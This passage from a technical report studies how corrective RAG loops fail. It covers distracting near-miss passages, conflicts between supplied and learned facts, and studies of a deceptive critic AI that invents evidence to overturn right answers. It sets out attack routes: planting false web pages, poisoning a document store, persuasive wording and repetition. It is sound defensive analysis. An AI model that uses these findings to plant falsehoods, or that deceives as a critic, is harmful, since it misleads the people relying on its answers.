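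Low scores create the other security risk, because they can send many questions to the open web even when an organisation has checked every document in its store, as the cardiology team did. In Yalavarthi's reproduction, 18.2% of PopQA questions triggered Incorrect and 27.4% triggered Ambiguous, so Corrective RAG as originally designed would have searched the web for 45.6% of them. On a set of school science questions, 88.3% triggered Ambiguous, because the evaluator had learned from questions about named people and things. An attacker who cannot write to the store could publish a false page on a subject that the store covers badly, or that the evaluator fails to recognise, and wait for the search to find it.

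Yan and colleagues recognised that web pages can be biased or unreliable, and their system prefers sources such as Wikipedia. This reduces the opportunity for attack, but the organisation still has less control over these sources than over its own store. The evaluator then selects web paragraphs by relevance again, so this stage does not check the false page for accuracy either. An operator who values control more than coverage could have the system refuse to answer instead of searching the web, though this would leave more questions unanswered.

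### From random words to near-misses

Corrective RAG is based on the idea that irrelevant text harms answers. How much harm it does depends on the kind of text, which ranges from random words to near-misses, passages that share the question's topic but do not answer it.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the range with different texts placed before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". A model gives every possible next word a raw score, and a higher score makes the word more likely. The table shows how each text changed the score of the right word, "Berlin".

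| Text placed before the sentence | Kind of text | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Right answer | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Same relation, different country | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | -0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Unrelated sentence | -1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Longer unrelated sentence | -2.3 |
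| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False answer | -2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as the false answer did. But the answer changes only if another word scores higher than "Berlin". The false sentence introduced "Munich" as an alternative, while the sentence about computers contained nothing that could pass for a capital. The sentence about France even helped, apparently by indicating what kind of answer to give. The danger probably comes from text containing something the model could mistake for the answer, since similarity to the question is not harmful in itself. This is one example from a study that used five open models from 2019 to 2024.

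In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant information can substantially degrade models' arithmetic reasoning, and Yoran and colleagues found that irrelevant passages can harm the performance of retrieval-augmented models that haven't been trained to handle them. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, introduced a way to measure how misleading an irrelevant passage is. They give a model a question and a passage that does not contain the answer, and instruct it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. For a question q and a passage p, the distracting effect is

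DE(q, p) = 1 − P(the model replies "NO-RESPONSE" | q, p)

A value near 0 means the model treats the passage as unhelpful, and a value near 1 means it answers anyway. A model also scores high if it ignores the instruction and answers correctly from parametric knowledge, so the team mainly used the measure to compare passages for the same question, where this would affect all of them about equally.

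In one example, the question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One passage explains that the song's link with *Smokey and the Bandit II* is a misconception. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 on the small model Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Given both this passage and one naming the right film, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when a passage about Willie Nelson's other songs replaced the one about the misconception.

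The team repeated this comparison with seven open models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Each model received the passage with the answer, either alone or with a distracting one. "Weak" distractors had a distracting effect below 0.2 and "hard" ones above 0.8. Weak distractors lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 81.1% to 80.1%, and hard ones lowered it to 75.2%. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 82.6% to 79.4% with weak distractors and to 71.5% with hard ones. Across all seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points even though the right passage was present.

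Better search can make this problem worse. Among retrieved passages that lacked the answer, those ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect near the top of the list. Passages that a reranker wrongly scores as relevant also tend to distract the generator, so a relevance filter might remove the harmless irrelevant passages and keep the harmful ones. Corrective RAG's evaluator may be less prone to this than an ordinary reranker, because its negative training examples were passages that a search had returned for the question.

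In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) made near-misses by removing the answer from the correct passage. A model was supposed to give the answer if it already knew it, and otherwise to report that the information was missing. GPT-4.1 met the standard in 43.8% of cases with altered passages, compared with 64.5% when only the question's wording changed. The 43.8% figure covers both near-misses and passages that kept the answer in different words. Larger models did not always score better. With altered passages, Qwen3-14B reached 49.9% and Qwen3-32B reached 46.9%.

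### How much irrelevant text harms newer models

*Lost in the Noise*, by Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), compared unrelated text with near-misses across eleven tests of question answering, reasoning, behaviour and tool use. Each model was given each problem alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a near-miss generated for that problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with random chats and 38.3% with near-misses.

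Those averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results. With an ordinary average of the same scores, random documents lower performance by about 7% and near-misses by about 29%. The drop also varied widely between tasks. Near-misses cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several news articles, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics and from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA, another question-answering test. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how distractors will affect any particular system.

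Models given tools such as search and a calculator did better than the plain model on clean problems but worse on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent treats a distractor as reliable evidence and carries a mistake from one step into the next. A corrective loop might carry mistakes forward in the same way, though the study did not include one.

Unrelated text at first appears much less harmful in *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026). The researchers placed about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless letter strings before questions from four benchmarks, with the models' step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

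The averages hid larger changes on individual questions. Suppose that irrelevant text lowers a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 80% to 60% and raises its chance on another from 40% to 60%. The average change is zero, although each question moved by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change and ignored its direction. If Δᵢ is the change in the chance of a right answer on question i, their instability measure for N questions is

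INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

They also reported worst-tail degradation, the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Both measures would be above zero even if the added text did nothing, because a model's answers vary between attempts. The researchers ran each question 20 times with added text and 20 times without it, estimated how much of the change was due to chance, and subtracted that amount. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

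| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Average drop in the worst 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | -2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | -3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Some models did better with the meaningless text, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 8.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The questions most affected also differed by model, with almost no correlation between models. As few as ten meaningless tokens produced measurable changes, and so did random web pages. On both benchmarks where the team compared kinds of text, earlier conversations about other test questions caused the most instability, perhaps because they look most like the task.

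When an experiment on a corrective loop measures the harmful flip rate of a false fact, some of the flips may happen merely because the context contains more text. A fair comparison would insert neutral text of similar length into a second set of prompts and subtract the harmful flip rate found there. The adjustment would usually be small for a strong recent model, but it could be considerable for a model such as Mistral-Large-3.

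Other evidence suggests that capable models often answer well despite irrelevant passages. In the expert evaluation *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o often wrote accurate statements even when the passages it cited were off topic. Amiraz and colleagues cite earlier work in which random passages did not harm answers, while related but unhelpful ones did.

### What reduces the harm

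Longer reasoning reduces the harm from unrelated text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4.1's average drop on the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, even the lowest level of reasoning removed much of the instability, though moving from medium to high didn't reduce the worst drops any further. Longer reasoning may not help against near-misses. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models wrote more reasoning as the distractor became more similar to the question, but their accuracy still fell. The extra reasoning may not have caused those errors, since a confusing passage could both lengthen the reasoning and make the answer worse.

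Training can also help. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, each with five passages chosen to be highly distracting, apart from an occasional relevant one. When none of the passages in a test prompt contained the answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, and the model also improved on three other sets of questions. Ordinary training on retrieved and reranked passages raised accuracy only to 19.9%. When a passage did contain the answer, ordinary training did slightly better, at 63.2% against 59.8%, so the model trained to resist distraction was somewhat worse at using good evidence, and a corrective loop needs both abilities.

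Lee and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning on worked examples. It lowered Qwen3-4B's average score with near-misses from 24.6 to 16.7, which they attribute to the model losing abilities it already had. Their tests covered eleven varied tasks, while Amiraz and colleagues trained and tested only on factual questions, which may explain much of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones, raised the same score to 31.5. Adding a reward for finding the useful part of the context raised it to 33.4. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained less, going from 41.6 to 44.4.

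Developers can also intervene in a model without retraining it. Kukreja and colleagues linked the harm from unrelated text to about ten attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Blocking their access to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, with a limited loss when the added text was helpful.

Zhang and colleagues found that the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, often made the model more sensitive to irrelevant text. For Google's open model Gemma 4 12B, the average drop in the worst tenth of questions grew from 24.5 points to 40.7, even as accuracy improved from 58.5% to 78.5%.

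Unrelated text is a poor tool for an attacker because it may spoil some answers but improves others, and the attacker cannot easily choose which wrong answer the model gives. A near-miss passage gives more control because it can mention a particular wrong answer without asserting it. A filter that checked only for truth would probably keep the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, since the passage correctly describes the film's link with the song as a misconception.

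## When models believe a supplied fact over what they learned

A passage that only mentions a wrong answer can distract a model, but a poisoned fact asserts the wrong answer, so the generator has to choose between its context and its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Researchers study these knowledge conflicts by putting a passage that contradicts the model's knowledge directly into its context. The experiments have no retriever, verifier or attacker, so they test only how the generator answers after reading an injected fact.

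### How the experiment works

The researchers first ask the model a question without any passage and record its answer. They then ask the same question again, this time after a passage that supports a different answer. The second answer can match the learned one, the supplied one or neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give a simple example. The question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. A model answers "Germany", and an accurate passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The researchers change "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage and ask again. The model still answers "Germany", so parametric knowledge wins. (In this early version the model saw the accurate passage when it first answered. Later studies usually ask with no passage at all.)

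Over many questions, the counts give a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = learned answers / (learned answers + supplied answers)

If a model gives 300 learned answers, 500 supplied ones and 200 others, its ratio of learned answers to learned and supplied answers combined is 300/800, or 37.5%. Some studies report the opposite, the rate at which the model follows the context. Neither number is a harmful flip rate, which measures how often a false passage turns a correct answer into a wrong one, because the learned answer may already be wrong. Only studies that first check whether the learned answer is correct can measure how much damage a false passage does.

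### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, a language model from before the chatbot era, to answer questions from a passage. After the name swap, models trained on Natural Questions, the set of Google queries, still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on a set of news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched neither the original answer nor the swapped-in name. On questions from the training set, the memorisation ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

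Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) seemed to find the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, with fluent passages that a language model had written to support another answer. When the context contained two such passages and none supporting the model's original answer, the models usually followed the context. On questions about little-known people and works, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2.

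Xie and colleagues also tried name swaps on the same models, which mostly kept giving their learned answers, as in the earlier work. So the difference can't arise only because newer models accept supplied facts more readily. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the clues a name swap leaves behind. A passage that calls London the capital of the United States but still mentions the Washington Monument points to the right answer, whereas a passage written as a whole contains no such clue.

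Familiarity with an answer also partly explains why models keep it over a supplied fact. For one T5 model that Longpre and colleagues tested on unseen questions, the memorisation ratio was 27.1% when the right answer had appeared somewhere in the training questions and only 1.5% when it had not.

The fluent passages changed the models' answers much less often when the context also contained a passage supporting the learned answer. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's memorisation ratio rose to 65.4% and ChatGPT's to 43.0%. With two contradicting passages and one supporting passage, the ratios fell to 50.3% and 30.0%. The order of the passages strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B kept its learned answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, while order had little effect on GPT-4. An attacker who plants one false passage among several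 accurate ones is thus less likely to change the model's answer than one whose passage is the only evidence in the context.

### A proposed reconciliation

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the older studies disagree because they compare different situations. In the first, the model is given one document and answers, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the learned answer already appears in the context, for example because the model has just stated it, and how well the model learned the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions specify which source to follow. Longpre's name swaps and Xie's single-sided tests both belong to the first situation, but their documents differ in quality. Xie's two-sided tests belong to the second.

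Jeripity Venkata tested the framework on five models with 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote a given work. Each supplied fact was one false sentence naming the wrong person. In the first condition, the model saw only that sentence and the question. In the second, the model answered first and was then told in the next message that a new source contradicted its answer. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

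| Model | Right answers with no document (%) | Followed the false sentence alone (%) | Followed it after answering first (%) | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

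The second condition resembles the step in a corrective loop where, after the generator has answered, the software flags a problem and an injected fact follows. Four of the five models still switched in well over half of cases, while DeepSeek V3 often gave neither answer. Models switched less often on well-known facts. GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of the most obscure questions and 71.0% of the best known, measured by monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page. In a regression across all the questions, each increase in page views by a factor of about 2.7 was associated with 31% to 40% lower odds of following the false sentence, depending on the model.

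The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly unaided, so many of these switches replaced one wrong answer with another. A variant of the second condition measured harmful flips, in which a model switches from a correct answer to the false one. A single message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93.2% of 234, and Llama 4 Maverick on 56.6% of 221. GPT-5.5 and Claude switched much more often in this variant than in the two-message version, where the earlier answer appeared in the conversation as their own turn. The way a loop formats its retry message therefore probably affects how readily a model accepts a false fact.

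The framework is useful for sorting experiments, but some of its parts have better evidence than others. Jeripity Venkata infers the effect of coherence from the older papers and doesn't vary it directly. The framework also reduces the 2021 result to a single figure, 47%, although Longpre's ratios range from 1.5% to over half, depending on the model's size and how familiar the answer was. The questions come from one dataset, which is mostly about films and books.

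Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, supply the missing test of coherence. They gave 31 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, either a bare false statement or a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same falsehood. The fluent passage raised context-following in every model, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. This supports the proposed explanation. However, putting a paragraph about plant cells between the bare statement and the question also raised context-following in one Pythia model, from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by as much as 38.8 points. Some of what looks like persuasion in a particular model may therefore come from the layout of the prompt.

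Coherence may also matter less for the larger commercial models. A single unsupported sentence swayed most of those in the table, perhaps because it had no surrounding text to contradict the false name.

### Task and plausibility

The last column of the table suggests a simple defence: instructing the generator to trust its own knowledge over unverified documents. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) give reason to doubt that this works against a plausible falsehood. They questioned each of six models in several ways to establish what it believed. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one is a dance party.

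In one task, the model had instructions to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when it contained an implausible contradiction and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Disagreement alone therefore explains only part of the drop. Stronger wording in the instructions changed the scores but not their order.

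The 33.7% score measures agreement with the model's own earlier answer, not correctness. The researchers drew their questions from collections in which each question has at least two acceptable answers, and the plausible passages argued for one the model hadn't given. GPT-5.2 may therefore have switched to a reasonable answer in some cases. The result shows that the model failed to follow the instruction, but it isn't a harmful flip rate.

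This may also explain why GPT-5.5, under a similar instruction, followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time. It received a single false sentence on a question with one right answer, along with an explicit warning that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.2 received whole passages on questions where the opposing view could reasonably be defended. The instruction probably protects well against a bare false claim and much less well against a plausible, well-argued passage. Jeripity Venkata notes that nobody has tested such prompts against a deliberate attack.

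Models also sometimes relied on what they had learned when told to use only the passage. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower in Sun and colleagues' tests when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's learned knowledge. The conflict hardly affected performance when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. A loop that prompts its generator to restate the retrieved evidence will therefore pass on a false fact more reliably than one that prompts it to weigh the evidence.

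None of the plausible passages in these results was certain to be false. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) addressed this gap in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, which tested five more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They kept 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then supplied a document arguing for a wrong but believable option. Overall, the models chose the wrong option in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the right answer more often than the others. The models were much better at rejecting the false claims in an older benchmark, FaithEval, many of which violate common sense, so tests that use absurd falsehoods make models look safer than they are.

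### Wording, certainty and repetition

The wording of a false claim can affect how much it persuades a model. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and analysed 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. After each claim they asked two yes-or-no questions, one about the true fact and one about the false claim, and counted the model as persuaded only if it got both wrong. They left out facts the model didn't already know.

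Across the models, claims ranked significantly above chance in persuasiveness when they were phrased as commands to remember something, written in formal language, attributed to an authority or written in the tone people use with children. They ranked significantly below chance when they were hedged, reported as somebody else's belief or phrased as questions. Emphatically certain claims did not rank significantly above chance, so weak wording seems to reduce a claim's influence more reliably than strong wording increases it.

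A correction message in a loop is normally formal, cites a source and tells the generator to fix something. If the ranking carries over to larger models and longer messages, which the experiment cannot establish, an ordinary correction already has several of the features that make a false claim persuasive, so an attacker wouldn't need to add them. A verifier that expresses its doubts could then make the generator more likely to keep a right answer, but also more likely to ignore a justified correction.

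Making a false document look more authoritative does not always make a model more likely to act on it. Luo and colleagues presented their false documents as anything from a social media post to a scientific article, then asked models to use them in a task, such as drafting a leaflet. The format made little difference to how often most models complied. Claude Sonnet 5 complied less often when the documents were more formal, perhaps because these contained more false detail to object to.

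The wording of the question can matter as much as the wording of the claim. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3-14B was given the same false statement before two different prompts about a country's capital. It never gave its learned answer when the prompt was in question-and-answer form, but it did so 95.0% of the time when the prompt began a sentence with "Of course" and left the capital for the model to fill in. How readily a model follows its context therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, which is a good reason to test a corrective loop with its own messages instead of relying on published rates.

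Simply repeating a false statement can also make a model more likely to follow it. When the statement was repeated once, every Pythia model in that study followed the context in at least 85% of cases. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage raised reliance on it about as much as adding a written explanation, and that the remaining mistakes tended towards whichever answer appeared more often. In a corrective loop, each failed round may add another copy of the same injected fact to the generator's context. A model that resists the fact in the first round may then accept it in the second or third, although none of these studies tested repeated rounds.

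Size and training have less consistent effects. Du and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues both found that larger open models tended to rely more on parametric knowledge. In Du and colleagues' study, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made most models less likely to follow false claims, but it made Qwen3-8B more likely to follow them. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that this training made Qwen3 models depend more on context in general, while it made one version of Mistral's Ministral 3 depend on it less.

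### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the activations. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into probabilities for the next word and compared the supplied answer with the learned one:

gap at a layer = log P(supplied answer) − log P(learned answer)

A positive gap means the model favours the context over what it learned. Across the model families, the gap became decisive only in the second half of the layers. The method shows at which layer the preference becomes readable, but earlier layers may already have done much of the computation that produces it.

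Intervening in the activations gives stronger evidence about causes. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, ran four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions with and without a contradicting passage. They averaged the activations at one layer for each condition and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, that points towards parametric knowledge. While a model was answering, they changed its activations h to

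h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards its learned answer, and a negative α pushes it towards the passage. On questions with swapped names, a positive α raised the share of learned answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma 2 9B. A negative α raised Llama's share of answers from the passage from 49.4% to 55.5%. The same direction worked on other datasets and improved the models' use of retrieved documents and long conversations.

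*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports evidence that following the context and recalling facts depend on partly separate mechanisms. Scrambling one component of the activations in four of the later layers of Qwen3-8B cut the model's preference for the supplied answer from 88% to 37% on name-swap questions, but barely changed its accuracy on factual questions asked without a passage. On a second set of conflicts, the preference fell much less, from 98% to 85%, so the passage also affects the answer in ways that don't depend on this component.

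An operator running an open model could in principle use such a control to make the generator more sceptical whenever an injected fact comes from an unverified source. But the direction Lou and colleagues found separates context from memory without indicating which is right, so turning it towards memory would block true corrections along with false ones.

### The dilemma for a corrective loop

A generator that always keeps its learned answer cannot be corrected, and a generator that always follows its context can be misled by anyone who controls the injected fact. The accounting formula for corrective loops makes the problem more exact. Suppose the generator adopts an injected fact with chance f, whether the fact is true or false. As before, a is the initial accuracy, and c and w are the chances that the verifier flags a correct and a wrong answer. Let t be the chance that the fact injected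 after a justified flag is true and settles the question, and q the chance that the fact injected after a mistaken flag is false. The recovery rate is then f·t and the harmful flip rate is f·q, so one round changes accuracy by

f · [(1 − a)·w·t − a·c·q]

The rate at which the generator follows its context multiplies the gains and losses equally, so it affects the size of the net change but not its sign. With a = 0.9, c = 0.1, w = 0.7, t = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the bracket is 0.063 − 0.045 = 0.018. A generator that always follows its context gains 1.8 points, and one that follows it half the time gains 0.9. If an attacker raises q to 0.9, the bracket becomes −0.018, and the same two generators lose 1.8 and 0.9 points.

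One argument for following the context is that models often don't know the answer. The five models in Jeripity Venkata's test were wrong on 38% to 60% of the questions when they answered unaided, and no model can learn an organisation's private records or next year's rules in training. Facts also change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup, which Argentina held until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before the final has seen the outdated answer many times, and since models are most likely to keep their learned answer when a fact is well known, it may reject the correction it needs. Following the context also gives operators more control, because they can inspect a document and fix it within minutes but cannot easily inspect or fix what a model has learned. Longpre and colleagues took this view in 2021 and trained a model to follow the text by using passages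 in which the answers had been swapped. Its memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on familiar answers, and its accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7.1 points.

Keeping the learned answer makes the most sense when the generator is already good and the verifier is not. The loop can then spoil far more answers than it can fix, and many of its flags are mistaken, as they were in the cardiology audit. Parametric knowledge is also the only evidence in the loop that doesn't come from the document store, so it may be all that contradicts a poisoned passage. Corrupting a single passage is generally easier than corrupting what a model learned from many texts, and facts that appeared often in training are more likely to be right and harder to overturn.

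Whether a model should prefer the supplied context or what it learned therefore depends on the source. Following the context is probably right for a closed store that experts have checked, but probably wrong for a page fetched from the open web. Using a single fixed setting for both would be a mistake, as would a general instruction to trust or distrust documents. A generator that adopts true facts more readily than false ones would help in either case. Llama 4 Maverick has some of this ability. In the single-message test, it adopted the supplied fact on 83.0% of the questions it had answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 98.3% and 98.2%.

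A generator could also report the disagreement instead of silently choosing one answer. Luo and colleagues found that only about a third of multiple-choice responses mentioned the conflict, although every prompt contained one. In all five models, responses that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. This correlation may arise partly because obvious falsehoods are easier both to notice and to reject. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Software that reads the reasoning could catch some of these cases and pass both answers to a person. In the more realistic writing tasks, however, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which an attacker would choose and a reader would be least likely to question.

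## Critics that cite evidence for a wrong answer

In most of the knowledge-conflict experiments, a false passage appeared in the model's context on its own. In a corrective loop, it usually comes with a verdict that the generator's last answer was wrong, and often with an argument for a different answer. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tests that combination. A generator answers a question, a critic objects, and the generator may revise its answer. The critic is a verifier that explains its verdict in words. In this study it is also the attacker, and it fully controls one message per round. The results cover only how the generator responds to an objection, because the study didn't test poisoning a document store or deceiving an honest verifier.

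### Six kinds of critic

Ming and colleagues sorted critics by intent and by knowledge. A hypercritical critic objects to every answer, right or wrong, as a fault-finding verifier with no access to the truth might. A malicious critic objects only when the answer is right, which means that the attacker has to know the right answers. (The team left constructive critics, which try to help, to earlier work.)

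A critic with no knowledge only complains that the answer looks wrong. A critic with parametric knowledge argues from what it learned in training, and in these tests it was allowed to invent studies and statistics. A critic with web access quotes real passages and names their sources.

The same model normally played both generator and critic. The generator had instructions to assess the criticism carefully and revise only with good reason, so the results describe a model that had already been told to be cautious. The five models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 32B, and two OpenAI models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini. All date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current models.

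### What one objection does

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, objections with invented evidence lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 considerably more than baseless objections alone. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after one baseless objection from a hypercritical critic, and to 54.6% when the objection included invented evidence. Qwen2.5 lost only about 6 points after a baseless objection but 27.3 points after one with invented evidence.

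Inventing evidence made the critic no more effective against o4-mini, whose accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.4% after invented evidence and to about 93% after a baseless objection. GPT-4o lost more accuracy when the critic sounded scholarly, while o4-mini lost more when the critic was conversational and tried to raise doubts, falling to 91.3% on ARC-Challenge. Both patterns held on all four question sets in the study. Ming and colleagues conclude that neither style has a consistent advantage. That is true across models, but a developer who tested only the scholarly critic would have underestimated the risk for o4-mini.

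A stronger critic did more harm when it used the scholarly style. Qwen2.5's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 criticised it, compared with 68.0% when it criticised itself. The choice of critic made almost no difference with the conversational style.

### From accuracy to harmful flips

A fall in accuracy understates how many right answers a critic overturns, because a hypercritical critic also prompts some repairs. The paper reports the recovery rate, so the accounting formula for corrective loops, with every answer flagged, can be solved for the harmful flip rate h:

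h = [a + (1 − a)·r − new accuracy] / a

For every 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions, GPT-4o at first gets 965 right and 35 wrong. When a critic then objects in a scholarly tone and cites invented evidence, GPT-4o corrects about 20 of the 35 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 58.3%. After the objection, 546 answers are right, so about 526 of them must have been right from the start. The other 439 of the original 965, about 45.5%, have changed from right to wrong.

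For o4-mini, the same calculation starts with 976 right answers and 24 wrong ones. At a recovery rate of 34.0%, about 8 of the wrong answers become right. The final total is 954 right answers, of which about 946 were right from the start, so about 30 of the original 976, or 3.1%, changed from right to wrong.

The malicious critic leaves wrong answers alone, so a model's accuracy after the objection counts only the right answers it kept. GPT-4o scored 52.6% against this critic and o4-mini scored 94.6%, which matches the 526 and 946 above. The same calculation gives harmful flip rates for the other models and for two more question sets. In WinoGrande, the task is to identify which of two things a sentence refers to, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

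| Model | ARC-Challenge (%) | WinoGrande (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 63 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30 | 52 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31 | 38 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The reasoning models did much better throughout, but they too gave up more right answers on the questions they found hardest. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered only 20.3% of the obscure factual questions correctly, and its harmful flip rate, calculated the same way, was about 20%. Some of the right answers on hard multiple-choice questions were presumably lucky guesses, which a model has no good basis for keeping.

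These rates apply only to answers that receive an objection, and a real verifier objects to far fewer answers. The verifier in the cardiology loop wrongly flagged at most about 2% of correct claims.

### Objections backed by real web pages

For the critic with web access, the team built a benchmark called WAFER-QA. GPT-4.1 with web search looked for evidence for an answer other than the official one. It searched three times for each question, and the team kept the question only if all three searches found plausible evidence. That left 574 questions that come with a passage containing the answer and 708 that come without one. Going by the sample sizes in the paper, the team kept about a third of the questions. The filter excluded questions such as the capital of France, since no credible page supports a different answer.

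After a single objection with real quotations, the accuracy of most of the stronger models fell by more than 50%. The exception was o4-mini. Recovery rates were only 7.5% to 20.6%, which is unsurprising because the evidence always supports an answer that the official key marks as wrong.

This result is hard to interpret because WAFER-QA contains only questions for which a search can find evidence for a wrong answer. Suppose a question on a school test is which item is a non-renewable resource, the options include petroleum and aluminium cans, and the answer key lists petroleum. A web page could truthfully state that aluminium comes from bauxite, an ore that mines extract far faster than nature replaces it. A model that switches to the cans is marked wrong, but it has arguably responded to a fair point. Some of the switches counted as failures may therefore be reasonable.

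If models switched because they saw two defensible answers, they would probably mention both when invited to. In a separate test on the 708 questions without a passage, the team told the models to give several answers, or point out the ambiguity, where appropriate. The models did so in 14% to 27% of cases with the hypercritical critic and 8% to 15% with the malicious one. GPT-4o's rates were 26% and 15%, respectively. These results count against the charitable explanation but don't refute it, because models may have a habit of picking one option on a test.

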